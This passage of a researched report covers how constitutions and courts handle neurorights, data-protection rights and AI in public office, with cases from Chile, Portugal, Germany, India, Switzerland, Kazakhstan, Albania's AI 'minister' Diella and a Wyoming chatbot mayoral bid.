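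*Girardi v. Emotiv* appears to be the only case in which a Chilean court has relied on the clause to protect anyone's brain data. The defendant was a private company, and there seems to be no comparable ruling against a public body. Bravo mentions a later dispute over a company that gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises. The Valparaíso Court of Appeals rejected that protection action mainly because the claimant had sued the wrong party and had not established that the act complained of took place or that the claim was in time. Both cases leave open how Chilean judges would respond if the government collected the data and said that security required it.

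### The dispute over neurorights

The most common objection is that the clause is redundant. Belisario and colleagues say that a mind-reading machine would threaten the existing right to privacy without creating a need for a new right, just as the invention of a weapon does not change the content of the right to life. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Spichak that calls for new rights can do harm because they imply that existing rights do not cover the problem, which she describes as "a kind of a free pass". She would first test the limits of existing rights in court.

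Yuste answers that existing rights and privacy laws do not cover brain data adequately. His foundation reviewed seven international human rights treaties and found their protection insufficient. It also examined 30 user agreements from consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 gave the company rights that would allow it to sell the data. The survey is good evidence that people sign away their brain data, but it does little to show that a constitution must change, because a statute could forbid such terms and an existing regulator could enforce the ban. Alegre says that Europe already has rules against this kind of exploitation and that the problem is enforcing them against technology companies.

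Other critics object to the focus on the brain. The researcher Pablo López Silva argues that feelings and freedom belong to a whole person, and that a law that assigns them to one organ makes a philosophical mistake. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues answer that courts can read "brain activity" broadly enough to include a person's mental life. That reading removes the philosophical problem but makes the clause vaguer, since a judge would have to decide what counts as mental life.

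The German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz also warns of "rights inflationism", in which each new right makes the existing ones count for less. J. Carlos Lara, who directs the Latin American digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, fears that the debate distracts from data protection and other fundamental rights, and says that some prominent supporters greatly exaggerate what the technology can do. Even Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, who see neurorights as the next step in the development of human rights, write that reading thoughts and predicting intentions are for now confined to laboratories or science fiction. They compare brain data with genetic data, which lawyers came to treat as sensitive although European data law did not at first list them as such. The Chilean law professor Amunátegui Perelló (2025) likewise argues in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* that the devices themselves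 make such rights necessary.

The last criticism is that few people were behind the reform. Yuste supplied the list of rights, and his foundation helped to promote the amendment. Girardi sponsored it and then became the first claimant to use it. Bravo points out that Girardi and members of his legal team wrote an article in *Nature Biotechnology* on the effects of the lawsuit. Belisario and colleagues say the case was staged to lend legitimacy to the pending bill, and they quote Bublitz's warning that expertise in neuroscience is not expertise in regulation.

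Yuste told Spichak that some of the criticism was "poorly informed" and that some critics might have industry funding. The experts Spichak interviewed said they had received no funding from neurotechnology companies. The critics' objection to Girardi's lawsuit seems their weakest, because campaigners often bring test cases to find out what a new rule means. The lack of debate in Congress is more troubling, because legislators who had argued over the text might have asked whether it was meant to apply when a government learns what people think without touching their heads.

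### Proposals in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina

Lawmakers elsewhere in Latin America have mostly copied Chile's approach. Do and colleagues describe two proposals to amend Mexico's constitution that were pending in March 2024. One repeated Chile's wording and would have required the state to respect mental privacy and integrity, while the other would have given Congress the power to legislate on neurorights, AI and cybersecurity. In Brazil, a senator proposed in June 2023 to add mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to the federal constitution, but nine months later the proposal was still waiting for a rapporteur to review it. Neither country seems to have adopted a national amendment since. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added mental integrity to its own constitution in December 2023.

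Argentina's proposals have been ordinary bills. One would let courts admit evidence from neurotechnology that infers mental activity, which suggests that governments may want to use these devices as well as regulate them. A newer one, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Ley de Protección de la Actividad Cerebral, Privacidad Mental y Neurodatos* (2025), would protect mental privacy and cognitive liberty by regulating technologies that record, decode or alter neural signals. Like Chile's clause, it focuses on the nervous system. Brazil's proposal is broader because its rule on algorithmic transparency could apply to software that never receives a brain signal.

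### A loyalty test without a sensor

Suppose Chile's government gives an AI system the messages that 50,000 teachers sent from their work accounts and asks it to score each teacher's loyalty to the president. Officials then use the scores to decide whom to promote. The system uses only the teachers' words, not data from brain-reading headsets.

Whether the clause applies depends on what "information derived from" brain activity means. The more natural reading is information obtained by measuring the brain, because the full sentence deals with the use of technology on people and its sponsors were worried about neurotechnology. On that reading, the clause does not cover the loyalty scores. A literal reading would cover the messages, since every sentence a person writes begins in the brain, but it would also cover every letter, exam paper and tax return in the country, and a court would have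 no way to say where the protection stopped.

The teachers' case involves no signal, but Stanford Law School discusses a different kind of inference, in which software turns an EEG signal into a score for stress or attention. The words "derived from" cover such a score fairly clearly, but who regulates it remains unclear.

Their lawyers could cite the amendment's first sentence, which does not mention the brain and requires all technological development to respect mental integrity. The *Emotiv* ruling helps them somewhat, because the judges found a violation of integrity as well as privacy even though Insight recorded Girardi's brain activity without changing it. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues criticize the ruling for conflating the two ideas, but the teachers could use that conflation to argue that a secret profile of their convictions also violates their integrity. The argument would still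 stretch the ruling, because the judges tied their finding to a device that handled the brain's electrical activity.

Older law protects the teachers better than the new clause does. Article 19 No. 4 protects their private life and personal data whatever the source. The data-protection statute that applied in Girardi's case also bound public bodies, and its list of sensitive data included political opinions (Rodriguez Astudillo, 2024, *Tratamiento de los Neurodatos en Chile*). An official could process such data only with the person's consent or where a law allowed it. In this example the old right covers something that the new clause misses, so the new clause is weaker than the critics who call it redundant suggest. The older law's weakness is its exception for processing that a law allows, because a government with a majority in Congress can pass such a law.

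The legal scholar Nita Farahany proposes a broader right, cognitive liberty, which combines self-determination, freedom of thought and mental privacy. It would protect people from technology that predicts their mental states, even if it uses no neural data. A constitution could apply the idea to the state by forbidding public bodies to infer anyone's political opinions by automated means, from any source. Such a rule would cover the teachers, but the drafters would need exceptions, since a detective who reads a suspect's messages under a warrant may have to work out whether a threat was politically motivated.

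They would still have to find out about the scores. Girardi knew that Emotiv held his brain data because he had bought the headset and opened the account, whereas a teacher would see only that someone else got the promotion. The protection action is open to anyone and covers threats as well as completed violations, but the claimant in the iris case lost partly because nobody could establish that the act had happened. Relief was also slow and narrow in Girardi's case. Nearly 17 months passed between the arrival of his headset and the final ruling, and the order to delete data covered only his recordings. If one teacher won a similar order, the government would keep the other 49,999 scores.

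The clause would protect the teachers far better if the government made them wear brain-reading headsets while they answered questions about the president. They would know about the test, the information would clearly come from their brains, and a court could stop it before the next session. A government that only wants to know who is loyal has little reason to risk a court order when it already has the teachers' messages.

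## Digital rights in constitutions and what courts have done with them

A digital right is a constitutional right concerning personal data, digital communication or automated processing. The Chilean teachers with secret loyalty scores would need one that covers their messages. They would also need some way to sue before they could prove anything, and a court order that reached all 50,000 scores. Four features of a digital right matter most when the opponent is a government:

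1. Whom it binds: public bodies, private companies or both, and whether it binds the legislature as well as officials.
2. What it forbids or requires. A clause against "unlawful" processing, for instance, may stop nothing once a statute has made the processing lawful.
3. Who may sue, and whether that person must first show that the state used her data.
4. What a court may order, from deleting one person's file to shutting down a system.

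### Portugal: a year of everyone's phone records

Portugal's constitution has regulated computers since 1976, two years after its dictatorship ended. Under Article 35, people may see and correct the computer records about them and learn what the records are for. Others may access those records only in exceptional cases set by statute. The article also forbids the state from giving each citizen a single national number.

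In 2008 Portugal passed Law 32/2008 to carry out a European Union directive. The law required phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data on every customer for one year. The companies had to record who contacted whom, when and for how long, on what device, and where a mobile phone was at the time. They also had to log missed calls, but the law forbade them to keep the content of any communication. Investigators of serious crime could ask for the records.

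The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in April 2014, but the Portuguese statute stayed in force for another eight years. In 2017 Portugal's data-protection authority decided to stop applying the statute in its cases. The Constitutional Court took a more lenient view of the statute that summer, mainly because Portuguese law controlled access to the records better than the directive had.

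The Ombudsman, an independent official elected by parliament, disputed that reasoning in a request set out at length in the Tribunal Constitucional's *Acórdão n.º 268/2022* (2022). She argued that the state intrudes on people twice, first when it makes companies store the data and again when investigators read it. She considered the first intrusion serious even if nobody ever reads the data, so good rules on access cannot make up for it. The constitution lets the Ombudsman challenge a law in the abstract, so she did not have to find a customer whose records the police had misused.

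The court ruled largely in her favour on 19 April 2022. According to a later judgment on the case-law site jurisprudencia.pt, it held that the storage rules violated Article 35 and the right to privacy, read together with the constitution's requirement that limits on rights be proportionate. The statute covered everyone, whether or not anything connected them to a crime, and did not require storage inside the EU, where regulators could supervise it. The court also struck down the access rule because it did not require that people be told investigators had read their data, even once this could no longer endanger the investigation or anyone's life. A duty to notify would address the teachers' first problem, that they don't know about the scores.

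The declaration had general binding force, so the duty to store the records ended for every company and every customer. It also applied retroactively from the statute's beginning, which cast doubt on evidence in criminal cases that had relied on the records. Parliament soon tried to restore general storage with a shorter retention period. The president sent the bill to the Constitutional Court before signing it, and in December 2023 the court rejected general storage again. Conceição's *Análise das decisões do Tribunal Constitucional* examines the two rulings together.

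Parliament's next attempt became law in February 2024, and Ribeiro and Kindylidi (2024), in *Metadados, direitos fundamentais e o novo regime português*, trace it directly to the 2014 and 2022 rulings. Companies may still keep everyone's basic subscriber details and internet addresses, but they need a judge's authorisation before storing traffic and location data for investigators. The Portuguese state therefore lost an archive it had twice legislated for because of Article 35. That result took an ombudsman, a president and a court, none of whom answered to the government.

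### Germany: police data analysis

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not mention data. In 1983, in a case about a national census, the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to informational self-determination from the Basic Law's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of one's personality. In principle, this right lets people decide who may use information about them and for what.

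Forty years later the court applied this right to software. The state of Hesse had rewritten its police law in 2018 to allow, among other things, automated analysis of police data. Its system, hessenDATA, links previously separate databases and searches them together. The American data company Palantir supplies the software, according to Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023). Officers in Hesse used the system thousands of times a year. Hamburg had adopted almost the same legal power but had not yet used it.

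The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-liberties litigation group, challenged both laws. According to its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*, it filed the Hamburg complaint with the journalists' union, a lawyers' association and others. The Hamburg police had not analysed anyone's data, so nobody there could have shown that the police had analysed theirs. The court heard the complaint anyway because the law itself exposed people to that risk.

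On 16 February 2023 the court held both powers unconstitutional. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) identifies two intrusions, as the Portuguese Ombudsman did. The police intrude when they reuse data collected for another purpose, and again when the software combines old data into new knowledge about a person. The second intrusion can be worse than the original collection. Hesse's law let officers create comprehensive profiles "with just one click", and those profiles could include people named in police files as witnesses or victims.

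The Hesse and Hamburg laws put almost no limits on the data or methods police could use. They covered data mining, self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person might be. The judges assessed what the laws allowed, not what current software could do, so it didn't matter that the police did not yet have such tools. This rule is useful for AI because legislatures often write broad powers years before anyone can use them fully.

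The judges accepted that police may need automated analysis, but they set stricter conditions for more intrusive methods. The most intrusive methods require an identifiable danger to something as weighty as life, limb or liberty, meaning that facts already point to a particular threat taking shape. The conditions are looser for milder methods, and if a statute limits the data and the methods so tightly that the software reveals no more than officers could realistically have found by hand, though more slowly, it may be enough to respect the purposes for which the police collected the data.

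That last rule uses the work of human officials as a baseline, but it protects people only from what the software finds out, not from how fast it works. In the donor audit, AI agents would find the same discrepancies that human auditors would find over several months. A German court might therefore see no new intrusion, even though the speed leaves donors and judges no time to respond. The donors would have a better argument about purpose. If the state published the donor lists so that voters could see who pays for politics, it would need a new justification for using them to select people for audits.

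The court declared Hamburg's power void. It let Hesse keep its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under conditions that the judges wrote. Officers needed specific grounds to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They had to explain in writing each time why the conditions were met. They could not use data from phone taps, undercover agents, informants or similarly intrusive sources. Few courts would write operating rules for a police computer system, but otherwise the court would have had to switch off a tool that officers used every day or leave it unrestricted for months.

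The practice continued after the ruling. The court ruled only on the power to analyse data to prevent crimes, because it found the complaints about a second power, for averting dangers, inadmissible. Hesse passed a revised law in 2023 and kept hessenDATA. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that on the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, interpreted it as allowing automated analysis in principle and promised a legal basis for his own police system. Bavaria adopted one in 2024, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenged that law too in July 2025. So state governments had to set out publicly what their police may do with the software because of the right, and opponents had to sue again over each new law.

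### India: a privacy right and a national identity system

India built the kind of system that Portugal's Article 35 forbids. Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The executive started the program in 2009 without a statute and had enrolled more than a billion people by the time the Supreme Court ruled on it.

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the scheme in 2012. The government replied that the constitution contained no right to privacy. In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument and found the right mainly in the guarantee of life and personal liberty. The state may limit privacy only through a law that pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means, which is close to what the German right requires.

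In September 2018 a smaller bench applied the new right to Aadhaar, and four of the five judges upheld most of the system. They accepted that it collected little information and gave poor people a reliable way to claim food and other benefits, which they connected to human dignity. The government could still require Aadhaar for welfare payments and tax filing.

The majority did remove several parts. Private companies could no longer demand the number, and the government could not make people link it to their bank accounts or phones. Officials could keep records of identity checks for six months instead of five years. The judges also struck down a rule that let one middle-ranking official release data on national security grounds. They wanted a more senior official to make that decision together with a judge.

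Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, the dissenter, would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act, partly on separation-of-powers grounds. The government, which lacked a majority in the upper house of parliament, had passed the Act as a money bill, a category for taxes and spending that the upper house can delay but cannot reject. Chandrachud considered this a fraud on the constitution, while the other judges thought the label fitted because the Act was mainly about paying benefits.

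Parliament amended the Act in 2019 to let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if customers agreed. The amendment also required a more senior official to approve any release of data for national security, but it did not require a judge's approval. In January 2025 the government issued new rules that widened private access further.

The judges decided six years after Puttaswamy sued, when abolishing Aadhaar would have disrupted welfare payments to hundreds of millions of people. That may have influenced the majority, though they may also have been right that the benefits justified the system. The court had already ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking a number, but the government kept extending the scheme. The judges in the Hamburg case could take away a police power much more easily because the police had never used it.

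### Digital integrity in Swiss cantons

Some Swiss cantons (the country's member states) have begun to add a right to "digital integrity" to their constitutions. Supporters see a person's data as part of the person, like the body and mind. Geneva's voters approved the right on 18 June 2023 with 94 percent in favor (100,286 votes to 6,160). Neuchâtel's voters did the same in November 2024 by more than nine to one.

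Geneva's Article 21A includes protection against abusive processing of data about one's digital life, a right to security online, a right to be forgotten and a right to a life offline. It also lets the canton process personal data abroad only where the data are adequately protected. According to a Canton de Genève report, a Socialist member of Geneva's parliament asked in committee what the article would add, since the cantonal constitution already protected people against misuse of their data. The right to a life offline is probably the best answer, because a data-protection clause does not normally require an office to keep serving people in person.

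*Message concernant la garantie des constitutions révisées* (Conseil fédéral suisse, 2024) explains that, under Swiss federal law, cantons may not regulate how private companies process data. Geneva's right therefore applies only to cantonal and municipal authorities and to bodies that carry out public tasks for them. That disappoints people who worry about technology companies. Excluding companies does not weaken the right as a restraint on an executive, but the canton also cannot bind the federal government, which runs the army and the intelligence service. No court appears to have used the article yet to stop a government system.

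A popular initiative in Zurich went further, calling for six rights, including a right not to be judged by a machine and a right not to be monitored, measured and analysed. The wording of either right would plainly have covered the loyalty scores. The initiative was a general proposal, so the cantonal parliament would have had to draft the clause if voters had accepted it.

The cantonal government objected that existing rights were sufficient, that the initiative raised hopes about private companies that a canton could not fulfil, and that running paper and digital services side by side would be expensive. A committee of the parliament shared much of this criticism and backed a softer counterproposal by eight votes to seven. Under its text, published in the Kantonsrat Zürich's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die kantonale Volksinitiative* (2025), people would have had a right in principle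 not to be monitored "permanently", and decisions restricting fundamental rights would "as a rule" have come from a natural person and not exclusively from an algorithm. That wording would easily have allowed a school official to refuse a teacher a promotion after reading the teacher's loyalty score.

Zurich's voters rejected both texts on 30 November 2025. The University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025) reports that 74.6 percent voted against the initiative and 55.6 percent against the counterproposal. Opponents had read the right not to be judged by a machine as a general ban on automated decisions and AI in government. Geneva's text contained no right that specific. Three votes are too few to prove much, and Zurich's government campaigned against both proposals, but the results fit a familiar pattern in which people readily approve a broad principle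 and hesitate when it would change how government offices work.

### Kazakhstan: a data right under a strong president

Kazakhstan's new constitution took effect in July 2026, after a referendum on 15 March. In the translation that accompanies Tengrinews' *Draft of Kazakhstan’s new Constitution published ahead of referendum*, Article 21 guarantees privacy and protects people against the unlawful gathering, processing or use of their data, expressly including by digital methods. It also protects the confidentiality of digital communications. The constitution addresses data far more explicitly than the German Basic Law does.

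President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev says his reforms aim for a strong president, an influential parliament and an accountable government. Parts of the constitution support that description. It calls human beings and their rights the state's highest value. It limits a president to one seven-year term and prohibits changing that limit. The president's close relatives may not hold civil service posts. Voters elect all members of the new single-chamber parliament, the Kurultai, whereas the president appointed some members of the old Senate. The constitution also prohibits restricting rights for political reasons, and a donor or teacher could cite that rule along with Article 21.

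Amnesty International's *Kazakhstan* calls the same document a blatant attempt to concentrate presidential power. The organisation says that a state-appointed commission wrote it hastily, and that the authorities detained journalists, lawyers and bloggers who criticised it. It also objects to vague grounds for limiting rights, such as public morality. International human rights treaties no longer take precedence over national law, and the Constitutional Court may block decisions of international human rights bodies that it finds unconstitutional. Citizens who lose in domestic courts therefore have less chance of relief from international bodies.

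The articles on the presidency support much of Amnesty's complaint. The president alone appoints and dismisses the prosecutor general, the human rights commissioner, and the heads of the Constitutional Court, the Supreme Court and the election commission. He needs the Kurultai's consent to appoint the other ten judges of the Constitutional Court, but if the Kurultai repeatedly refuses, he can in most circumstances dissolve it. Deputies who accuse a president of treason lose their seats if the accusation fails.

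Article 21 is also weaker than it looks, because it prohibits only unlawful processing. Another article lets the state limit rights by law where necessary for purposes such as national security and public order. It also lists several rights that the state may never restrict, but those in Article 21 are not among them. While the Kurultai is dissolved, the president may issue decrees with the force of law, so for about two months, until a new election, he could legalize his own data processing by decree.

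European rights also have exceptions. Portugal's Article 35 allows access where a statute provides for it, and the German judges accepted police analysis in principle. These exceptions mattered less because judges in those countries asked whether the statute itself went too far. Kazakhstan's judges could ask the same question because their constitution includes the word "necessary". But the president nominates those judges and can dismiss the head of their court, so a judge who ruled against him would be doing so under his power.

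### What makes a right a restraint

| Right | Whom it binds | What it demands | Who may sue | What courts have ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, Article 35 | Legislature and officials, as well as companies | Limits on storage and access | The Ombudsman, among others, without a victim | End of general storage for everyone |
| Germany, informational self-determination | Legislature and officials | A precise statute with proportionate limits | People whom a power could plausibly affect | One power void, the other under interim rules |
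| India, privacy | Legislature and officials | A law with a legitimate aim and proportionate means | Affected people, directly in the Supreme Court | Some uses stopped, the system kept |
| Geneva, Article 21A | Cantonal and municipal bodies | Protection from abuse, security, an offline option | People whom a cantonal act affects | No known ruling |
| Kazakhstan, Article 21 | Not specified | No unlawful processing | Everyone, through the courts | No known ruling |

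The wording of these rights explains surprisingly little about what courts have done with them. The German right is not written out in the constitution, yet a court used it to stop a police power. Kazakhstan's right explicitly mentions digital technologies, but the president chooses the senior judges. The Portuguese and German challengers could contest a law without first proving harm to a particular person, and a win changed the rules for everyone. Girardi, who sued in Chile over his own headset, had neither advantage. India's court had equally wide powers but used them cautiously, partly because it was ruling on a system that people already depended on. A drafter who wanted to restrain an executive would therefore do well to write the rules on standing, deadlines and remedies into the constitution along with the right, and to keep the executive from appointing judges.

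Even where these rights succeeded, governments could still pass new statutes. Portugal and Hesse both did so, and each new statute allowed less than the one before. A government with a majority can usually pass such a statute, but it has to state openly what it wants to do with people's data, and opponents can then challenge the new text.

In all three countries where courts intervened, the challengers had a published law to challenge. They would have no such law if a ministry quietly used an AI system to score its teachers based on their messages. In Germany, scoring them without a statute would be unconstitutional, and in Portugal, Article 35 restricts computer processing of political convictions. But the Ombudsman can bring an abstract challenge only against legal rules, so someone inside the ministry would still have to tell the teachers about the scores.

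## Requiring that public offices be held by human beings

A human-officeholder requirement is a rule that only a natural person may hold a public office. Most constitutions imply such a rule without stating it. If a country such as Albania were found to be secretly scoring its teachers, parliament could question the minister in charge and prosecutors could charge him if he had broken the criminal law, but both steps depend on the minister being a person.

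### Offices and the people who hold them

An office is a position that the law creates, with duties and powers that remain when the officeholder changes. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a legal person such as a company or a city, which can own property and sue but acts only through the people who run it.

The US Constitution does not explicitly require a president to be human. It says that no person may be president without being a natural-born citizen at least 35 years old, and software has no citizenship. It sets lower minimum ages for members of Congress. Legislators, judges and executive officers must swear or affirm that they will support the Constitution. Congress may impeach and remove civil officers, who may still face trial and punishment in the ordinary courts, but software cannot be imprisoned.

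The Constitution sets no age or citizenship requirement for federal judges or heads of departments, so the inference that they must be human rests mostly on the oath and on impeachment. An oath is supposed to bind the conscience of whoever takes it, but a determined government could still argue, though weakly, that a program qualifies because it can recite the words. A drafter can rule out this argument with one sentence requiring officeholders to be human. Without that sentence, a court would probably settle the question only after the government had appointed a program, when people might already have relied on thousands of its decisions.

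American state legislatures have mostly addressed whether AI can be a legal person, rather than whether it can hold public office. In 2022 Idaho prohibited granting personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, which went to a House committee in autumn 2025, would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from serving as company directors or managers.

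Laws that deny AI legal personhood help to prevent a company from shifting liability onto its software, but they do little about public office. A company is already a legal person and still cannot be governor, so a lack of personhood is not what keeps AI out of office. These laws also don't stop an agency from letting software decide who gets a licence, since the agency can do that without treating the software as a person. A proposed amendment to California's constitution instead regulates decisions.

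### What US appointments law implies for AI

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the US Constitution, requires the president to nominate the officers of the United States and the Senate to confirm them. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers", who work under a superior. The clause doesn't cover ordinary employees. Its purpose is to let the public see who is responsible for a bad appointment.

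The Supreme Court classifies federal officials as officers rather than employees if they hold a continuing position established by law and exercise "significant authority" under federal law, a phrase from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court applied this test to the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of these judges, chosen by SEC staff rather than the commissioners, had fined an investment adviser, Raymond Lucia, $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The Court held that the judges were officers because they took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that became final if the commissioners declined to review them. Lucia got a new hearing before a different, properly appointed judge.

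If the SEC gave the same work to an AI system, a court could treat the system as a tool and attribute its decisions to the official who deployed it. The court would then ask only whether that official was validly appointed. Alternatively, it could hold that the system's decisions were void because it was doing an officer's job without any officer. No court appears to have chosen between these views. The second fits *Lucia* better, since the Court cared about what the judges did and not about their title. The first would be far more workable for governments, and judges may well accept it where an official has read a decision before signing it.

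*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) also requires that inferior officers be supervised. Administrative patent judges could cancel a patent, and no superior in the executive branch could overturn their decisions. The Court held, five to four, that this power was incompatible with their appointment as inferior officers. It remedied this by letting the Senate-confirmed director of the Patent Office review their decisions. An AI system that issued final rulings that no superior could review would fail this test even if a court accepted that software could be an inferior officer.

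But the Court did not require the director to review every decision, only to have the discretion to do so. When the company Arthrex asked for its review, the director's post was vacant, and a lower official who was filling in refused the request. An appeals court upheld that arrangement in 2022. A director who could reopen any ruling by an AI system would still be the accountable superior that *Arthrex* calls for, even if the system issued 10,000 rulings a day. Reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would leave her less than three seconds for each.

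### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system called Diella, shown on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Diella had begun as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Microsoft helped to launch the project, according to AP (2025). Within a few months Diella had recorded nearly a million interactions and issued more than 36,000 documents, according to AFP's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026). Rama said Diella would take charge of public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and make them completely free of corruption.

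The legal documents were worded more cautiously. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the list of ministers President Bajram Begaj approved did not include Diella. Instead, Article 2 of Begaj's 12 September decree appointing Rama made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, when parliament met on 18 September, Rama gave Diella the floor on the ground that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. The recorded speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," and opposition deputies walked out.

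The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitutional meaning of "minister" is inseparable from a physical person who is accountable to citizens. DW cites Article 100 of the constitution for this requirement, but that article covers the Council of Ministers' policy role and how it takes decisions. Article 103 is a firmer basis because it allows anyone eligible to sit in parliament to become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible.

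It was also unclear whether Diella did any governing. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot", and four months later he still saw no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. The case is therefore weak evidence about rule by machine, but much better evidence of what a court does when a government gives software the title of an office.

Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul Article 2 and a sentence in the decree that appointed the rest of the cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without legal basis and had bypassed the safeguards for appointing ministers. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. The court's announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), laid down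 the general principle that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable for them.

The court considered three grounds of jurisdiction and found that none applied. It can review general rules, but the decree affected only Rama. It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It can also decide whether an official is eligible for office, but in its view Diella was not an official. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the full reasons, which the court published on 9 November. In them, the court describes the virtual minister as a program without legal capacity, used to process data in public procurement, and concludes that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges,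 Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

So the court accepted the opposition's main point, that Diella is not a person, and used it as a reason not to review the appointment. That is logical if Diella has no powers of its own. But the government may keep calling it a minister, and the judges did not decide how far Rama may rely on it when awarding contracts. A company that loses a tender might have to raise that question in another court.

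The difficulty over Diella was finding someone with standing, and deference to the government does not explain the result very well. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026) records that in February 2026, in a case also brought by 39 deputies, the judges unanimously annulled changes to parliament's rules that the governing majority had rushed through. In Diella's case, the most obvious candidates to bring a dispute over powers were the president, who had signed the decrees, and parliament, where Rama's party holds 83 of the 140 seats, and neither wanted to object. A requirement that officeholders be human should therefore be enforceable by a minority of legislators and cover the title as well as the powers.

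Diella has also led to a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice it uses. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports Bisha's account that she agreed to let the portal assistant use her likeness for one year, and that nobody told her about the cabinet post. She sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, a private company and the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs e-Albania, for €1 million. The government has called her claim "nonsense". In February 2026 an administrative court refused to suspend the use of her image during the case, and there appears to be no final ruling yet.

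AKSHI itself is under criminal investigation. In December 2025 a court placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a group that rigged the agency's tenders, and accuse others of forcing competitors to drop their complaints, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). By October 2026 the former director was still under investigation and had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The allegations remain unproven and do not concern Diella's own work. They are still awkward for a government that presented software as the cure for corrupt tenders, because people choose what data the software receives and what happens to its results.

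### Why accountability seems to need a person

The main argument for a human-officeholder requirement is that accountability requires someone who can explain a decision, resign or lose office over it and, in serious cases, go to prison for it. For example, a special anti-corruption court suspended another member of Rama's cabinet, Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku, during a criminal investigation. Rama challenged the suspension, but the Constitutional Court left it in force, as Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) reports. The judges said that a minister, "like any individual, remains subject to criminal liability". The case against Balluku and 27 others went to trial in November 2026, according to Almakos' *Nga Igli Tare tek Arbër Abazi, Ergys Verdho, Pandeli Carapuli e Viola* (2026). She has to answer the charges, though she may be acquitted.

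None of this would work on Diella. A deputy could question it about a tender and receive a fluent reply, but the people who operate the system would control what it could reveal. Removal is the one sanction that is easier to apply to software, because somebody can switch it off, but it would lose most of its value. The threat of dismissal restrains ministers because they want to keep their jobs, and seeing one minister in court may restrain the next. Human officials may also be willing to give up their posts, as the Treasury and IRS heads were when they refused to carry out Nixon's audits, and an official who resigns in protest tells the public that something is wrong.

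The decree made Rama answerable for Diella, so a defender could fairly say that nobody escaped responsibility, and the arrangement is clearer than most for government software. But it moves responsibility to the person who already has the most power. An ordinary procurement minister would have had her own legal duties, and Rama would have needed her cooperation to favour a company. Replacing her with Diella removes a person who might refuse.

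Giving an AI the title of minister can also make it harder to see who is to blame. BiEPAG's *Albania’s AI Minister dilemma*, a commentary very hostile to Rama, warns that a government could present rigged awards as mathematically objective or attribute them to an "algorithmic glitch". Bisha's lawyers and the AKSHI prosecutors easily found people and organisations to pursue. Finding someone to pursue would be harder if a contract went to the wrong company because of a model's training data, since nobody may have intended the result and many crimes require intent.

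### A human title and a machine government

The most serious objection to this requirement is that a human may hold office while an AI makes the decisions. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising that VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology, would make all the decisions while he attended meetings and signed papers. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified elector, and so a real person, could be a candidate, but local officials let Miller himself run. OpenAI cut off the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller received about 3 percent of the primary vote.

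A human-officeholder requirement would not have stopped Miller, an adult resident who could take the oath and go to prison. It would not have required him to make his own decisions once in office. OpenAI's decision also shows that a private company could have withdrawn the city's real decision-maker overnight, which is a separate problem from personhood.

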